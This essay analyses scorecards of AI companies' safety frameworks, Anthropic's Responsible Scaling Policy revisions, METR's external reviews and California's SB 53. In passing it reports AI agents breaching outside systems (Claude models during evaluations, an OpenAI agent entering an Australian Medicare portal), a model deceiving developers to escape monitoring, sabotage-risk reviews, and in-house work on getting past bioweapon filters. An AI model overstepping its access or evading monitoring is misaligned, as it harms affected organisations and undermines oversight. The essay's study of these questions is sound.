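Stelling and colleagues scored the text of companies' frameworks, which does not always match what the companies do. xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish them. A company with careful staff and cautious lawyers may also do more than it promises, especially now that California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework.

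The scores also measure whether a company has a process, which is weak evidence that the process is good. A company could earn marks for setting a capability threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model, or for hiring an auditor who lacks the expertise to find problems.

Scoring also took judgement. Two researchers did the initial scoring, each covering different criteria, and two others checked the results for consistency. The researchers admit that reasonable people might disagree about whether a company has "partially" addressed a criterion, which earns 25 percent, or "moderately" addressed it, which earns 50 percent. Such differences in judgement could easily account for Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI, but not for the much larger gap between Anthropic and Cohere.

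SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, as the researchers disclose in a footnote. G42 came third, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind, with scores of 90 percent on five criteria. Even if nobody favoured a client, G42's rank is weak evidence that it manages risk better than Google DeepMind does. People who believe in risk committees and annual audits will recommend them when helping with a framework, and will also give higher scores to frameworks that include them.

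The study's assessment of Anthropic, which it ranks first, is also out of date. The researchers scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, and Anthropic has issued five versions since. The first of these, a rewrite in February 2026, dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. The researchers had given Anthropic 50 percent for its policy on pausing, which contributed about 1.6 points to its overall score. Without those points, Anthropic would have ranked behind OpenAI, although other changes in the rewrite may have added points. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so the scores here are best read as a record of what companies had promised by 2025.

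### Other scorecards, other winners

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies on how much they disclose about their foundation models, which are general-purpose models that other people can build products on. Its 100 indicators cover the data, labour and computing power that go into a model, the model itself, and how people use it after release. A company can score well without having a safety framework.

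The average score was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of the first edition in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, how people use their models, and how that use affects the economy. The missing information about use and effects matters most to affected communities, who need it to judge deployment risk. Companies published many test results, but often with too little detail for anyone to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, so outsiders can't tell how much of a test a model had already seen.

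The newest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) is the broadest of these scorecards. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked seven experts to grade nine companies using evidence on 37 indicators, which range from safety tests and privacy to military contracts and the treatment of whistleblowers. Each expert decided how to weigh the indicators within each area, and the institute averaged their grades.

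Anthropic came first with a C+, or 2.66 on a scale that runs to 4.3. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C and Meta a D+. The Chinese companies Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Anthropic's score has barely changed in a year. It was 2.64 in the July edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and 2.67 that December. Over the same period, DeepSeek's score rose from 0.37 to 1.02, then fell to 0.47. Changes in the evidence, the indicators and the panel probably contributed to such a large swing, along with changes at DeepSeek.

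The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators to grade safety frameworks, but had its own panel do the grading. Anthropic's framework rose from a C+ in the December edition to a B- in July, even though reviewers criticised the company for abandoning its promise to pause. The institute praised the new policy's detail and its commitments to outside audits. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have published no framework, yet both got a D-, largely because of the rules Chinese companies work under.

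A fourth scorecard, *Silent Updates* (2026), compares what nine developers disclose about their models after release. A different company, OpenAI, came first, and Meta came last with about a third of OpenAI's points.

| Scorecard | What it measures | Typical result | First | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI study | Promises in written frameworks | Median 18% | Anthropic, 34% | Cohere, 8% |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index, December 2025 | Disclosure about models and their use | Mean 41 out of 100 | IBM, 95 | xAI and Midjourney, 14 |
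| AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Experts' view of safety practices in general | Mean 1.27 out of 4.3 | Anthropic, 2.66 | Mistral, 0.33 |
| *Silent Updates*, August 2026 | Disclosure after release | Mean 44% | OpenAI, 62% | Meta, 22% |

Most of the disagreement comes from what each group chose to measure. Stelling and colleagues put Meta a point ahead of Google DeepMind, while another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5. The SaferAI researchers explain that Meta described its threat scenarios and monitoring more explicitly, while Google DeepMind hedged its promises with phrases such as "if deemed necessary". Scorers who also count published safety research and model cards rate Google DeepMind more favorably. Both results can be right, but readers can't tell from a ranking alone what was measured.

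The effort a company puts into the scoring process also affects its score. Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepared their own transparency reports scored considerably higher. Seven did so in 2025, but Anthropic did not, so the researchers assembled its report themselves. The Future of Life Institute counts answering its own survey as one of its 37 indicators. Another indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable. A company could reasonably disagree with that call but would lose credit for doing so.

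None of the 37 indicators concerns public input into a company's decisions. Six of the institute's seven experts work at universities in Britain, Canada, China or the United States, and the seventh runs a youth advocacy group. The institute made sure to include companies from North America, Europe and Asia, which it calls the leading AI continents. Nobody on the panel works at an institution in Africa, Latin America or South Asia, so people there are left out of both the scoring and the companies' decisions.

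### Whether scoring changes what companies do

People who publish scores usually hope to embarrass companies into doing better. The Future of Life Institute says it wants to create "reputational pressure" to offset the rewards for putting profit before safety. Stelling and colleagues expect a similar effect, but the research they cite for it is thin, and none of the four works is about AI companies. Two are about whether a good social record helps a company attract staff, and one is about naming and shaming corporate offenders. The fourth, presumably cited by mistake, is about contraceptive knowledge among teenagers in Nigeria.

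Better evidence comes from the early history of the Foundation Model Transparency Index. In October 2023, the researchers scored ten companies on 100 indicators, using only information that was already public, and the average score was 37. Six months later, for *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, they used the same indicators but asked companies to submit reports. Fourteen did, and the average rose to 58. According to Wan and colleagues, companies revealed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, and some set up internal procedures for answering. Several disclosed for the first time how much computing power they had used to train their main models. Some disclosures took little effort, such as clarifying that they had used no human labour to create training data. But the companies made the new information public because the researchers asked for it and scored them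 on it.

The effect did not last. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that only 30 percent of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports in 2025, down from 74 percent in 2024. The fall in the average score is harder to interpret, because the researchers had added new indicators and made several old ones stricter. But some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 and withheld all three in 2025, although its total score remained among the highest.

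Wan and colleagues found that the five Frontier Model Forum members they scored (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all ranked in the middle. They suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but see little reward for an excellent one. If so, scoring can get companies to disclose a minimum amount, but it won't make the leading companies compete to be the most open.

The Future of Life Institute has had similar results with its survey. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, called it a win for transparency that, for the first time, five leading companies had taken part. Five also took part in 2026, but xAI, which had answered earlier editions, did not. xAI's grade has since fallen from a D to an F. A company that expects a bad grade may see no downside to ignoring the survey.

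The Future of Life Institute also advises companies on how to raise their scores. In July 2025, it suggested that Anthropic could improve with "relatively modest effort" by publishing its full whistleblowing policy, as OpenAI had done. Staff and outsiders would benefit from being able to read the policy, but such advice can also teach companies to produce whatever documents the scorers look for.

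xAI and Google DeepMind weakened some of their most important commitments after outside scoring had begun. *Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Says* (Chow, 2024) reported SaferAI's first ratings in October 2024, and *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (Semafor, 2025) covered another round, published on 17 July 2025. In August 2025, xAI issued a new framework that replaced "would" with "may" in many places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. The next month, Google DeepMind revised its framework and removed the names of the three internal councils that had overseen the policy. It also changed one threshold from a model that doubles the pace of AI research to one that accelerates it "substantially". Stelling and colleagues marked both companies down and found no clear justification for the changes.

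The retreat has since spread. Reviewers for the 2026 AI Safety Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger levels. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that voluntary safety rules were eroding before governments had replaced them. Nobody knows whether the companies would have retreated further without the scores, because there is no comparable group of unscored frontier developers.

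Improvements in the frameworks have other plausible causes. Anthropic writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that its example encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but the timing fits, since those frameworks appeared before SaferAI had rated any company. The law is another likely cause. The Future of Life Institute notes that five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Meta, one of the five, rose from sixth place to fourth.

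Fung and colleagues would look for readers who can penalize a company for a bad score. Business customers may be such readers, because they can ask questions before they sign a contract. Wan and colleagues found that the four companies that sell mainly to businesses (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) were considerably more transparent than the others. All four also wrote their own reports, so the comparison does not isolate the influence of customers. But it suggests that a large buyer, such as a health ministry choosing a model for its clinics, might get a company to disclose more by making disclosure a condition of the contract than index publishers can by grading the company.

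Scorers also depend on companies to keep publishing. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which tracks thirteen organisations, warns that developers increasingly share information privately, and that new laws and voluntary commitments encourage this. Regulators in Brussels or California may learn more, but researchers who score companies from public documents would learn less, as would a ministry in Nairobi that relies on their work and receives none of the private reports.

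## How companies publish, redact and revise their frameworks

Everyone who scores or criticises a framework depends on what its developer releases. The developer also decides what to redact and when to revise the document. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best case to study, because it is the oldest framework, Anthropic has revised it eight times, and outside experts have reviewed several of the company's risk assessments.

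### Nine versions in under three years

The 2023 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called its packages of protections AI Safety Levels. GovAI notes that Anthropic promised to pause if these protections fell behind, to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer and to update the policy regularly. The table draws on the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

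| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Replaced fixed tests with a written case that a model is far enough from each threshold; allowed six months between full assessments instead of three |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes; dropped a promise to design the next level's tests in advance |
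| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Stopped requiring security that could withstand sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Full rewrite, with a roadmap and risk reports; dropped the unilateral promise to pause |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarified the threshold for automated AI research and the company's freedom to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust demand outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
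| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Revised the automated research threshold again; required the company to disclose that it has made redactions |

After its first year under the policy, Anthropic admitted four lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late and replaced some of the tasks that the policy specified. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and the tests in one area were not designed to establish the policy's sixfold safety margin. Anthropic judged the risk minimal in every case. In version 2.0 of the policy, it extended the deadline, clarified the wording about tasks and dropped the sixfold margin, saying that nobody could yet predict such margins with confidence.

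Anthropic may have revised its rules because it learned from experience, or it may have weakened them to match what it was already doing. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because Anthropic itself reported the lapses, judged how serious they were and rewrote the rules. But outsiders know about the lapses only because Anthropic published them, and a company that had kept quiet about similar lapses would have looked better.

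### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. It justifies dropping that promise by arguing that the danger to society depends on every developer. If a careful company paused while careless ones carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic concedes that this has not yet happened, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

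Anthropic's policy now separates what the company plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For AI that could automate the work of top research teams, the policy recommends that developers make a strong argument that even attackers backed by the most powerful states could not steal a model and cause a catastrophe with it. Anthropic's own plan at that threshold includes ambitious research into this level of security, logs of all critical development work, and published risk reports. The company will urge the industry to adopt the stronger standard but will not promise to meet it alone.

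Anthropic would still delay development in two situations. If it had a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one, it would wait until it could make a strong case that catastrophic risk was contained. If every competitor with such a model had strong protections, it would wait until its own were at least as good. The policy does not oblige Anthropic to stop if a competitor is close behind and careless. The company admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

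Critics, including reviewers for the AI Safety Index, accuse Anthropic of abandoning its promise to pause. Such a promise matters most when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic already had competitors in 2023. Its reputation for caution also helped it recruit. Amodei writes that many recruits joined because the company was known for a responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell that to the companies they turned down. Anyone who took a job there because of the promise to pause has reason to feel misled.

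One developer's pause cannot remove a danger that others are also creating, as the collective-action argument holds. But the argument's strength depends on how close and how careless those other developers are, which outsiders can rarely check. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument in a risk report, it must explain how it compares with its competitors and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The pause on general releases that Eadicicco reported in November shows that the company is still willing to hold models back, but the 2023 promise covered development as well as releases.

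### What Anthropic publishes now

When Anthropic released version 3.0 of its framework, it said it wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. One result is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for security, safeguards, policy and alignment (making models behave as intended). Anthropic calls them "not hard commitments but rather public goals" and grades its own progress.

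One of Anthropic's goals was to develop, by 1 January 2027, an in-house method of getting past the filters that stop Claude from helping with chemical and biological weapons. The method had to be at least as good as the hundreds of people in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find flaws. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met the goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with bounties that had run from April to September. Unlike most company goals, this one was specific enough for Anthropic to fail publicly, although Anthropic itself chose the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result.

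The other new document is the risk report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. Each report covers all of Anthropic's public models, plus any internal ones that pose significantly more risk of misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. Anthropic must describe the dangers it considered, its test results, its protections and the risk that remains, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. It must also report notable departures from the protections it described in the previous report.

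Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is demanding to read. Its section on misaligned AI runs from page 17 to past page 80 and includes Claude's review of the argument. Few members of the public will read the report, but journalists did. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, highlighted the disclosure that these filters had been missing for eleven months and noted that Anthropic had revised its February verdict for the worse. A scorecard based only on written promises would not include this information.

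Anthropic says it may redact a risk report to meet legal obligations or to protect intellectual property, public safety or personal privacy, and it may also redact for other reasons. Since July it has had to disclose that each redaction exists. It aims to give a brief reason, but warns that this will often be very general. At least 200 employees must receive the unredacted report, and they can object if they think the public version omits too much. Before July, all staff with regular clearance were entitled to the unredacted report.

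### When an outside review is compulsory

The policy requires an external review only in certain circumstances. The process has six steps.

1. Anthropic decides whether any model in the report is "highly capable", meaning that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research.
2. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the trust decides whether the public version is "significantly redacted". It is if a reader could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with the conclusions.
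3. If both conditions hold, Anthropic must arrange at least one full review. If they don't, the trust can still demand a review, which may be public or private.
4. Anthropic selects the reviewers after consulting the board, and the trust must approve them. They need expertise in testing for dangerous abilities, and can have no financial interest in Anthropic.
5. The reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the trust. Anthropic may remove only what the law or the protection of its legal rights requires. It asks for public comments within 30 days.
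6. The reviewers publish their findings, including whether the redactions were reasonable. They must keep confidential information secret but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct.

A model can cross the threshold in the first step in two ways. The first is to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. The second is for AI progress to double in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration. In Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency together normally improve ninefold in a year, so doubling the speed would mean two years of progress in one, or an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

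Because both conditions must hold, Anthropic could redact most of a report on a model just below the threshold, and only the trust could then insist on a review. Reviewers also arrive late in the process. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have already decided by the time the report reaches the board, so a critical review may embarrass the company without delaying a release. Anthropic hopes that reviews will eventually be finished before the board and trust consider a report. The policy does not require Anthropic to answer the reviewers' criticisms.

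### What the reviewers found

METR has done most of the reviewing so far. Its first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), covered the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would take actions on their own that contributed to a later catastrophe. METR saw the unredacted report and agreed with Anthropic that this risk was very low but not negligible. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic sent a revised version during that review and answered more than two dozen questions.

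The most critical review concerned the February 2026 risk report, in which Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Most of the company's autonomy tests had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines this survey, whose key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer was "<50% chance", so someone who put the chance at 40 percent would have given the same answer as someone who put it close to zero.

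Five employees initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic followed up with them, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from private correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR also objected that ruling out full automation was not enough, because AI could speed up research dramatically while humans still set the direction.

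METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It based this on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. METR (2026) published the original review alongside an updated one, which assumed that Anthropic would correct its account of the survey. The review improved the public record, but it came out two months after METR started work, when the model was already in wide use.

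Reviewers of the August report had less favourable terms than the formal rule provides. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight and based solely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of both this review and the February one, but it did not veto or redact anything in either. However, a reviewer who knows that a company can suppress a review may soften it in advance, and nobody outside could detect that.

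Anthropic seems to have arranged these reviews voluntarily. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that the trust had not used its new power to request a review of the August report, and urged it to request one next time at the latest.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low. But it disputes a judgement that matters for the review rule, because it considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review alongside a wider study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the study as finding that AI abilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March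 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read the study and the policy and thought that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold had already been crossed.

If Anthropic agrees, an external review becomes compulsory for any significantly redacted report that covers such a model. The company may have moved in that direction. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary of a Financial Times article, reports that Anthropic activated part of its policy in November, shortly before its stock market listing. This is weak evidence and does not establish that the review rule now applies.

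### How Anthropic changes its policy

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company must publish the new text on or before the day it takes effect and record the differences in a changelog. The policy doesn't provide for public comment or for sharing drafts with governments, users or affected communities, so they may first learn of a change on the day it takes effect.

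Anthropic does respond to some informal criticism. Readers pointed out two ambiguities in version 3.0 of its policy, and the company fixed them in version 3.1, released about five weeks after 3.0. The threshold for automated research referred to AI compressing two years of progress into one, which could mean doubling either the overall rate of AI progress or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic explained that it meant the overall rate. It also clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate, even if the policy does not require it.

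Anthropic said that neither edit significantly changed the substance, although it acknowledged in its changelog that the new threshold involved "some substantive changes". It revised the threshold again in July. Under the July wording, if AI progress would otherwise have slowed, automation that only keeps it at its usual speed does not cross the threshold, however large AI's contribution is.

In both revisions, Anthropic chose the definition of the threshold that is harder to meet. Anthropic reasonably explains that the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement and has proved difficult to define. But the threshold also determines when outside review becomes compulsory, so each revision made compulsory review less likely. A comment period would have let someone raise this point before the board voted.

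In May 2026, Anthropic's list of versions included marked-up comparisons for the small changes in versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for the February rewrite, which was the biggest change.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

Other leading developers also control revisions to their own frameworks. OpenAI's procedure resembles Anthropic's, with staff handling changes and directors reviewing the important ones. Google DeepMind is less clear about who decides. It also did not publicly explain why it weakened its framework in September 2025, whereas Anthropic gave reasons for its rewrite that critics could respond to.

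The companies also treat competition similarly. Google DeepMind's allowance for competitors with weaker protections is close to Anthropic's reasoning about collective action, and OpenAI and Meta have also retreated from pledges to pause. If each company treats the others' carelessness as a reason to continue development, they may all continue. Anthropic describes this problem, and private policies are poorly suited to solving it.

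Anthropic promises more external review than OpenAI, which treats it as optional, but the gap is smaller in practice. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the AI agents that developers use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part, though the pilot does not oblige them to do so again. METR reports that the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. The companies are easier to compare when one evaluator examines all four over the same month than when each negotiates the terms of a separate review.

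### Secrecy and trusted reviewers

The usual objection to more openness is that frameworks depend on information nobody should publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company wants to be publicly accountable, but that some of its information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. A technique for getting past a bioweapon filter, for example, would plainly help malicious actors. Anthropic's solution is to show the evidence to outside evaluators, who then publish their conclusions.

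The February review is good evidence that this can work. METR discovered the missing survey answer by questioning Anthropic privately, and a reader of the public report alone could not have found it. The reviewers could then describe the problem without revealing anything dangerous.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. Speeding them up may be a real safety concern, but withholding the information also protects Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell which motive mattered more.

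METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. In such cases, one evaluator's reading is a poor substitute for debate among several experts who can see the data. Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the study at all, and suggested that Congress obtain the full version.

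Anthropic began widening evaluators' access in October, three weeks before METR published that study. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that six METR employees moved into the company's offices with access similar to an employee's, and that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the company can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

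Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this kind of access. In the past, evaluators tested a finished model shortly before its release, but some of the worst failures could happen earlier, while a company is using the model internally. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of a model, and testing the model alone won't reveal gaps in them. The argument is sound, although Apollo has an interest in making it because it wants to become an embedded evaluator.

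A reviewer with access to a company is not necessarily independent of it. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to staff at AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those staff. Anthropic's rules for reviewers exclude relatives, romantic partners and housemates of its staff, but not friends. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it were held to the standard for financial auditors.

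Funding raises a similar problem. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the company and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so it has a commercial interest in the industry's success. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. The evaluators' work still has value. METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic several times, which a reviewer under the company's control would be unlikely to do. But voluntary evaluation is a weaker check than inspection that a company cannot refuse.

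The need for secrecy justifies withholding evidence much better than it justifies excluding people from decisions about values. A reviewer needs confidential data to judge how fast AI is accelerating research, but anyone can comment without it on whether a model's benefits justify a given risk, a question Anthropic must address in every risk report. Anthropic asks external reviewers to address four topics: the adequacy of the information, the rigour of the analysis, points of disagreement and ways to reduce risk. It does not ask them who bears the risk or whether those people would accept it.

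The objection is weakest for changes to the policy itself. Anthropic publishes the final text anyway, so releasing a draft a month earlier would tell an attacker almost nothing. The main drawback would be delay, since versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 came out 27 days apart and a month of comments on each would have slowed them down. Anthropic could have exempted urgent and minor edits and still consulted people on the February rewrite, when it gave up its promise to pause. A health ministry in Dhaka, for example, could have commented on that change without seeing the company's confidential information.

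## Disclosure laws and the people who helped write them

Until 2025, developers published frameworks mainly because they had promised to. In September of that year, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, made publication a legal duty for the largest developers. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act sets binding rules, and an EU code of practice sets out how developers can comply.

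These laws give outsiders access to documents that companies can no longer withhold at will. While the laws were being drafted, some outsiders also had a chance to influence what every covered company must do. No company has offered outsiders a similar chance to influence its own framework.

### What California makes public

SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its strictest requirements apply to "large" developers, which have more than $500 million in annual revenue. A large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework that describes its approach to ten topics, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the risks of using its models internally.

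| Information | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|
| The framework | Everyone | Reviewed at least once a year |
| A material change to the framework, with reasons | Everyone | Within 30 days of the change |
| A transparency report on a new model, with summaries of its risk assessments | Everyone | By the day of release |
| A critical safety incident | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery |
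| An incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A suitable authority, such as the police | Within 24 hours |
| A summary of catastrophic risks from internal use | The Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets |

A large developer that breaks its own framework now breaks the law, whereas the Seoul commitments were not legally binding. But the legislature let companies decide most of what goes into their frameworks. For example, a developer must describe how it uses third parties to assess risk, but the law sets no minimum for outside assessment. The law also gives company lawyers a new reason to prefer "may" to "will", because precise promises are easier to enforce than vague ones.

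SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The standard in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* closely follows this definition, so California's legislators did more than OpenAI to decide how bad an outcome must be to count as severe. They did not specify how likely such an outcome must be before a company has to stop, so each developer still sets that part of its risk tolerance.

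The "single incident" requirement also excludes harm that accumulates. If a model gave slightly worse medical advice in one language than in another, it could contribute to far more than 50 deaths across thousands of clinics without meeting the law's definition of a catastrophe. A transparency report must list the languages a model supports, but the law doesn't require the developer to disclose whether it tested its safeguards in each of them.

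Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. As far as those concerns allow, they must describe what kind of information they removed and why. They must also keep the full text for five years. Readers of the published version can't check whether the developer redacted it honestly, but an investigator could do so later using the full text.

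A large developer that weakened its framework today, as Google DeepMind did in September 2025, would have to give the public its reasons, but only after the decision. It would not have to respond to anyone who found them unconvincing.

### What only officials see

Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services can share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Some secrecy is reasonable, since a report on a stolen model might help someone steal another. But the list of recipients does not include foreign governments, even though many of a developer's users live in other countries.

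Two cases from 2026 show what this can mean. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the Australian government did not find out until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). In Canada, OpenAI refused to give the province of British Columbia the chat logs of a user who had killed eight people, and the province got them only through a lawsuit, according to CIVICUS Lens' interview with the researcher Caio Machado, *Without legal requirements, safeguards depend largely on each company's policies* (2026). A health ministry in Dhaka would probably find it harder to get an answer than Australia or Canada, which are rich allies of the United States with capable lawyers.

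California's definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. It covers stolen or altered model weights and loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers actual harm from a catastrophic risk. Deception by a model counts if the model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during evaluations, and Meta and OpenAI have disclosed similar incidents. Nobody reported a death or injury from them, so SB 53 probably did not require the developers to report most of them. The public learned about these incidents because the companies chose to disclose them.

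Members of the public can also report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services. The law doesn't limit this to Californians, so people in other countries could in principle file reports. The office must review developers' reports but only "may" review reports from the public. Developers must also give people a way to contact them, which is the closest the law comes to public input, but they don't have to reply.

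SB 53 bars developers from punishing employees who warn the authorities about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, but only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. Legislators removed the protection for contractors late in the process, though contractors can be well placed to notice a failure. For example, Anthropic's bioweapon filters were missing from its contractors' chats for eleven months.

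**Enforcement.** The attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million. An early dispute showed how hard it may be to prove a violation when a company writes its own rules and can claim to know best what they mean. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for a model with high cyber capability. OpenAI said it had complied. According to Fortune, the company argued that the safeguards were needed only if such a model could also work autonomously for long periods, and it called the framework's wording ambiguous.

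From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, with the details anonymised and combined. Outsiders will then be able to count incidents, but they may not learn which companies were responsible.

### What New York, Illinois and the European Union add

New York's RAISE Act follows California's model but gives large developers 72 hours, instead of 15 days, to report a critical safety incident. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that the state has opened registration for developers and that fines reach $1 million for a first violation. The bill the legislature first passed had allowed $10 million. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee developers and issue annual reports, so New York will have specialist staff, while California relies on an agency that also handles earthquakes and wildfires.

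Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Under California's law, a developer only has to describe how it uses outside assessors and how involved they were with each model.

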